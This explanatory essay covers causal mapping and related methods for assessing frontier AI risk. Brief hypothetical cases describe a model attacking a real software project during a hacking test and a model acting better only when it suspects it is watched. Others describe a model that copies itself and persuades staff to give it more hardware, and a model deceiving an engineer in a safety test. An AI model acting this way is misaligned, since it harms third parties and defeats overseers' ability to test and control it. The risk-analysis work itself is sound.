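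A developer could also use causal mapping to investigate something that has already gone wrong. In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model's hacking skills on a practice target, but the model attacks a real software project instead. The company stops the attack in time and wants to know why it happened.

The links below show how a group might begin. The evidence is as hypothetical as the incident:

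| Possible cause | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test gives the model internet access | The model can reach a real project | Access was on |
| The testers switch off cyber safeguards | The model attacks | Safeguards were off, but only a run with them on would show how much this mattered |
| The model thinks the target isn't real | The model attacks | In replays, the model attacked just as often after the testers told it that the project was real |
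| The model doesn't recognise the harm | The model attacks | In a separate conversation, the model described such an attack as harmful |

The evidence counts against the last two explanations, that the model thought it was in a game or didn't understand what it was doing, though many people would probably think of these first. A group would then have to look for another cause, such as training that rewards a model for finishing a task whatever gets in the way. They would mark it on the map as a guess until someone tested it.

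Investigators can check some links in a forensic map directly by running an AI model through the same situation many times and changing one thing. The technique's inventors never had this option, because nobody could build the Channel Tunnel again with faster approvals to see whether the shuttle wagons would arrive on time.

Replays are less reliable if the model notices it is in one. Suppose the company's next model attacks less often in the replays but remarks more often that the situation looks like a test. It may behave better in general, or only when it suspects someone is watching. A careful map would include a link for each explanation until an experiment distinguished between them. It would also trace back to the people who decided how to set up the test and what they expected the model to do.

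### The EU code and company practice

The European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. As Chin quotes it, the code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. Chin lists four systemic risks in the code: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code is not binding, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the European Commission has said its enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code.

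Both a causal map and a flowchart like Chin's could meet this definition of risk modelling. The flowchart is the easier choice for a signatory because each pathway has a clear beginning and end. Maps of competition between companies fit the definition less well because the risks they show don't stem from any one model.

There is little evidence about how AI companies use causal mapping. Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that companies already did some on whiteboards, but gave no example. They do describe a related exercise, in which OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before releasing GPT-4. The forecasters predicted, among other things, that a later launch would reduce competitive pressure. On a causal map, this prediction would be a single negative link from launch delay to competitive pressure. To map it with the forecasters, OpenAI would have had to ask why they expected that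 effect and what else a delay would change.

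## What can a causal map not tell a risk assessor?

A causal map can't show how likely an event is, or whether the beliefs behind its arrows are true. It also can't show whether a measure's good effects outweigh its bad ones, which matters in most safety decisions. Risk assessors can answer some of these questions with other techniques, but those techniques need far more input.

### Likelihood and net effect

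Suppose staff at an AI company are deciding whether to publish an outside audit's findings. Their causal map has two paths from publication to serious incidents. On the standards path, publication leads to stricter industry standards, which reduce incidents. On the racing path, publication shows rivals how advanced the company's models are, so the rivals hurry to catch up and cause more incidents. The staff can tell from the signs on the arrows that one path lowers the risk and the other raises it, but not which effect is larger.

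The staff could give each link a weight between −1 and 1, multiply the weights along each path and add the results. The weights here are invented:

| Path | Effect of publication | Effect on incidents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter standards | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Racing by rivals | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.36 |

The total is +0.06, so publishing would slightly increase incidents. But if the effect of publication on racing were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the racing path would contribute +0.27 and the total would be −0.03, so publishing would reduce incidents.

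Giving a link a size of 0.4 rather than 0.3 seems hard to defend. Osoba and Kosko (2019) note in *Beyond DAGs* that experts are far more likely to agree on a link's sign than on both its sign and size, and that the same expert may give different sizes on different days.

The calculation is still useful because it shows the staff which link to investigate. They could also look for a way to weaken that link, perhaps by publishing the auditors' findings on safeguards but not those on capabilities. That might improve the decision even if nobody ever settles the weights.

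### What fuzzy cognitive maps calculate

A causal map with weights like these is a fuzzy cognitive map, which Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. Each node has a value, usually from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and software updates all the values in steps:

Cⱼ(t + 1) = f(Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) × eᵢⱼ + Iⱼ(t))

Here Cⱼ is the value of node j, eᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node i to node j, and Iⱼ is any influence from outside the map. The software multiplies the current value of each node by the weight of its link to j, adds everything up, and applies a function f that keeps the result between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle or start to cycle.

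The simplest version of f turns a node on if its total is above zero and off otherwise. In the audit example, if publication is held on, standards and racing both turn on. The total for incidents is then −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, so they turn on too. Lowering the effect of publication on racing from 0.4 to 0.3 changes nothing, because racing would turn on even at 0.01. This version therefore ignores the size of the weight on which the decision depended.

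With a smoother function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the value for incidents settles at 0.550 without publication and 0.554 with it, or 0.548 with publication if the disputed weight is 0.3. These results agree with the hand calculation on the direction of the effect. But 0.550 does not mean a 55% chance of an incident, because this function gives 0.5 to any node that receives no input. An unconnected node for asteroid strikes would also have a value of 0.5.

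Osoba and Kosko describe a causal map's outputs as patterns rather than numerical predictions. In their map of a pod of dolphins, the brief appearance of a shark sets off a repeating sequence in which the dolphins bunch together and flee, tire, rest, and attract a shark again. If the shark keeps chasing them, the map settles into a different cycle. The map shows an analyst the order in which events tend to occur, but not how long each step takes.

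A causal map of conflict between the United States and China predicts war-like conflict for nearly 80% of the input scenarios. This figure is a share of the possible starting settings, all treated as equally likely, but people could easily misread it as an 80% chance of war. A company that reported "incidents in 80% of scenarios" from its own map would have to explain the difference to its board.

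### What it takes to get probabilities

A Bayesian network also consists of nodes and arrows, but it attaches probabilities to them. For the audit decision, the staff would need eight probabilities. Four would give the chance of stricter standards and the chance of racing, each with and without publication. The other four would give the chance of an incident under each combination of standards and racing. From these, the staff could calculate the chance of an incident if they publish and if they don't.

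These networks cannot contain loops. An analyst can still represent a loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each period, so that incidents this year affect regulation next year, which affects incidents the year after. But the network grows with every period, and someone has to justify the probabilities that link one period to the next.

Osoba and Kosko add that networks from several experts are hard to combine, because some experts draw arrows in opposite directions and create a loop. Fuzzy cognitive maps don't have this problem. Kosko invented these maps, so the paper's preference for them is unsurprising, but he and Osoba acknowledge that the maps give up numerical precision to allow feedback and make combination easier.

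Cross-impact analysis also produces probabilities, but for ten events each expert has to estimate 10 basic probabilities and 90 conditional ones, each the chance of one event if another occurs. The conditional estimates make it possible to catch contradictions. Suppose an expert gives event A a 20% chance, event B a 50% chance, and B a 90% chance if A occurs. The chance of A if B occurs must then be 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 36%. An expert who answers 70% has to revise at least one of the four estimates.

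Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis can take several months, and that they found no empirical studies of its accuracy. They warn that the simulations it normally uses concentrate on likely futures and may neglect extreme ones. If a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, 1,000 simulated futures will probably not include it. The technique also shows which events tend to occur together, but not which ones cause the others. Two companies might release models in the same month because one is copying the other, or because both have just received the same new chips.

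System dynamics, the kind of simulation used in the Channel Tunnel case, handles loops and delays best. The modeller divides the system into stocks (quantities that build up or drain away) and flows (the rates at which they change). The number of unsolved safety problems might be a stock, with discovery as the flow in and repair as the flow out. The modeller then needs an equation, with parameters, for each flow.

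The team that modelled a pause on AI in 2026 had to put AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, which represents full artificial general intelligence, many of the model's assumptions break down. The team also replaced sudden, unpredictable accidents that make headlines with a smooth "incident rate". This simplification could matter a great deal, because one shocking accident might lead to a law that years of minor harm had not.

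People often object that such models make guesses look like facts. The team reports the opposite experience, because defining things precisely enough to calculate with them exposed assumptions that nobody had examined. Both could be true, since a model's builders see weak points that people who receive a graph from it generally miss.

Drawing a causal map first and then simulating the important parts is a sensible compromise. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar for infrastructure in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*. They say qualitative causal loop diagrams may lack the rigour to test specific interventions, and that combining participatory mapping with simulation or network models may help. However, how strongly public anger leads to AI regulation is much harder to measure than how much traffic a bridge carries or how long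 a repair takes.

### Whether the map is right

A map contains only what its participants believe and mention, and one missing node can reverse its conclusion. Logan and colleagues give the example of stronger levees. A model may show that they reduce flood risk but omit that they encourage people to build in flood-prone areas, which puts more people at risk in the long run. An AI company could make the same mistake with a new safeguard. If the safeguard makes managers comfortable releasing a more dangerous model, a map without that link would overstate the safeguard's benefit.

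Choosing participants with similar views makes such gaps more likely. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop meant to produce a roadmap to human-level AI. The organisers invited 13 experts who all worked mainly on that goal. The experts tended to favour routes that matched their own research and never agreed on a roadmap.

The workshop did not use causal mapping. Gruetzemacher and Paradice treat its failure as the best evidence for trying techniques such as causal maps, which can show many routes at once. This seems too optimistic, because a map that included every participant's preferred route would have avoided the argument without showing which routes were viable.

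Agreement among experts can mislead too. Analysts can combine several experts' fuzzy cognitive maps by averaging the weights. Osoba and Kosko point out that if the sample of experts is close to random, the average approaches that of all experts. This removes individual quirks but leaves any mistake that most experts share. Averaging can also hide a dispute. If one expert gives a link +1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, the same as for a link nobody drew. An analyst should report the spread of answers as well as the average.

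For most risks, people would check the beliefs in a causal map against past cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains why this is difficult for frontier AI. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what attracted public attention rather than what was most probable or severe. They also can't include kinds of events that have never happened. Experiments can't supply this evidence for a link such as the one from an AI catastrophe to the collapse of a government.

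Cremer and Whittlestone have a good reply to this criticism. They say their aim is to make implicit assumptions explicit, not to produce a perfectly accurate map. Researchers already rely on unstated maps whenever they choose one project over another. A company that refuses to draw an uncertain map will still act on somebody's idea of what causes what, and its staff will find that idea harder to criticise. Cremer and Whittlestone are also cautious about adding numbers to maps of very broad questions, because the numbers might convey "a false sense of certainty".

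### Does mapping improve decisions?

It is unclear how much causal mapping affects the quality of a risk assessment. The accounts of the workshops in Shetland and Norway come from the researchers who ran them, and neither project had a comparison group. Koessler and Schuett cite no controlled study of the technique.

The evidence for competing techniques is often thin too. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the Delphi technique's long-term accuracy, which followed forecasts about mental health care in the United States for 30 years. The participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, while coin tosses would get nine right on average, but mental health care is a very different field from frontier AI. The inventors of system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how people and machines control a system, claim that it finds more causes of accidents than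 other techniques. Others think it may find different causes rather than additional ones.

A company could test causal mapping fairly cheaply. It could choose a past accident that investigators understand well but its staff don't know about, and give several teams only the information that was available before the accident. Half the teams, chosen at random, would list risks, and the other half would draw a map. Reviewers would then count how many of the real causes each team had identified, without knowing which method the team had used.

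Both groups would need the same amount of time, because a team given three extra hours will probably find more risks whatever method it uses. The reviewers should also count false alarms, or the trial would reward teams for naming everything they could think of. Even if the group using a map clearly did better, the trial would not show whether managers make better decisions when they have one. A second trial could test that by giving managers either a list or a map and asking them to choose between safety measures.

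### How much effort it takes

IEC 31010 says that causal mapping is not easy to learn, while Koessler and Schuett call it relatively simple. Both can be right, because it is easy for participants but difficult for the facilitator. Any participant can suggest that a tight deadline may lead to skipped tests, but the facilitator has to notice that "skipped tests" and "incomplete evaluation" describe the same node, ask whether an arrow points the right way, and stop the most senior person from deciding every link.

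Mistakes like these can change the results. If one node appears under two names, its links are split between them and neither looks central. If someone draws a direct link from deadlines to incidents in addition to the path through skipped tests, a reader may count the same effect twice.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that leading a group through causal mapping can be somewhat challenging. They suggest using software, which usually costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. A frontier AI company can easily afford that, but will have more trouble finding someone who has run such workshops before. Its first attempt should probably address a less important question than whether to release a model.

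### What it shows about safeguards

A causal map shows how a problem might spread, but building one doesn't require participants to ask what safeguards are in place to stop it. They can add safeguards as nodes, but many won't think to. Three other techniques each fill a different part of this gap.

A fault tree, which branches backwards from a failure, gives a probability for that failure if an analyst knows how often the basic events occur. Bow tie analysis places an unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The safeguards that should prevent the event or limit the damage go between them.

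Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow tie for an AI model that copies itself during training. One cause is that the model persuades someone to give it access to more hardware. Requiring several people to approve such access guards against this. On the other side of the diagram, the company may not know whether it has found all the copies, so it needs an automated way to detect them.

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis to find how the people and machines that control a system could take the wrong action, even when nothing has broken. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, a plane's wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which can give the brake controllers false information about what the plane is doing. With an AI model, the equivalent might be an engineer who lets training continue because the model deceived them in a safety test.

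| Technique | Feedback loops | Safeguards | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal map | Yes | Only if participants add them | No |
| Fault tree | No | As events that can fail | Yes, with data on the basic events |
| Bow tie analysis | No | Yes, for each cause and consequence | Not by itself |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Yes, between controllers and what they control | Yes, including how they could fail | No |

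Causal maps can include rival companies and regulators, an advantage that the table doesn't show. System-theoretic process analysis would normally leave them out, because it covers a system over which the organisation has some control. A causal map can also show that two safeguards depend on the same thing.

Suppose a company has an access barrier and an alarm, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But suppose they fail only when staff are rushing, which is 20% of the time, and each then fails half the time, independently of the other. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but both now fail together 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). A simple fault tree that treated the failures as independent would understate the probability of both failing by a factor of five. Engineers can add common causes to a fault tree, but someone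 has to think of them first. A map with arrows from time pressure to both safeguards would make this common cause hard to miss.

### Who should see the map

A good map of a company's weaknesses is also useful to someone who wants to exploit them. Koessler and Schuett warn that some bow tie diagrams need very strong protection for this reason. The same must be true of a causal map that shows which single failure would disable several safeguards.

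But secrecy makes the map less accurate because fewer people can correct it. A company could share the map's structure with outside experts without the details, for example by writing "access control" instead of naming the system. The experts could then question the links without learning how to break in.

It doesn't help with Cremer and Whittlestone's concern that a map could speed up capabilities research, because in that case the map's structure is the sensitive information. A company might reasonably share a map of how capabilities enable one another only with the people who plan its safety tests.

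### How far established methods transfer to AI

Other established techniques, like causal mapping, have problems when applied to frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management and sorted its unsolved problems by type. Some exist because scientists don't agree on an answer, some because frontier AI doesn't fit the established methods, and some because organisations don't apply what they already know.

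They attribute the difficulty of identifying complex interactions and unknown risks to a poor fit with existing methods. This supports the case for techniques for finding interactions, but it doesn't show that causal mapping handles them well enough. They class the problem of modelling how risks depend on one another as a lack of scientific consensus, partly because there is so little historical data.

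American aviation regulators expect failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and use these as a substitute for risk. A capability threshold doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model or how well safeguards would stop them. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record.

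Some of the older methods seem to transfer. Ziosi and colleagues describe work by Murray and colleagues, who split a scenario into steps, estimate what would happen without AI, and use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. It suits cyberattacks because they have recognisable steps and happen often enough to provide a baseline. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable history, so a company estimating its probability this way would have to rely much more on expert judgement.
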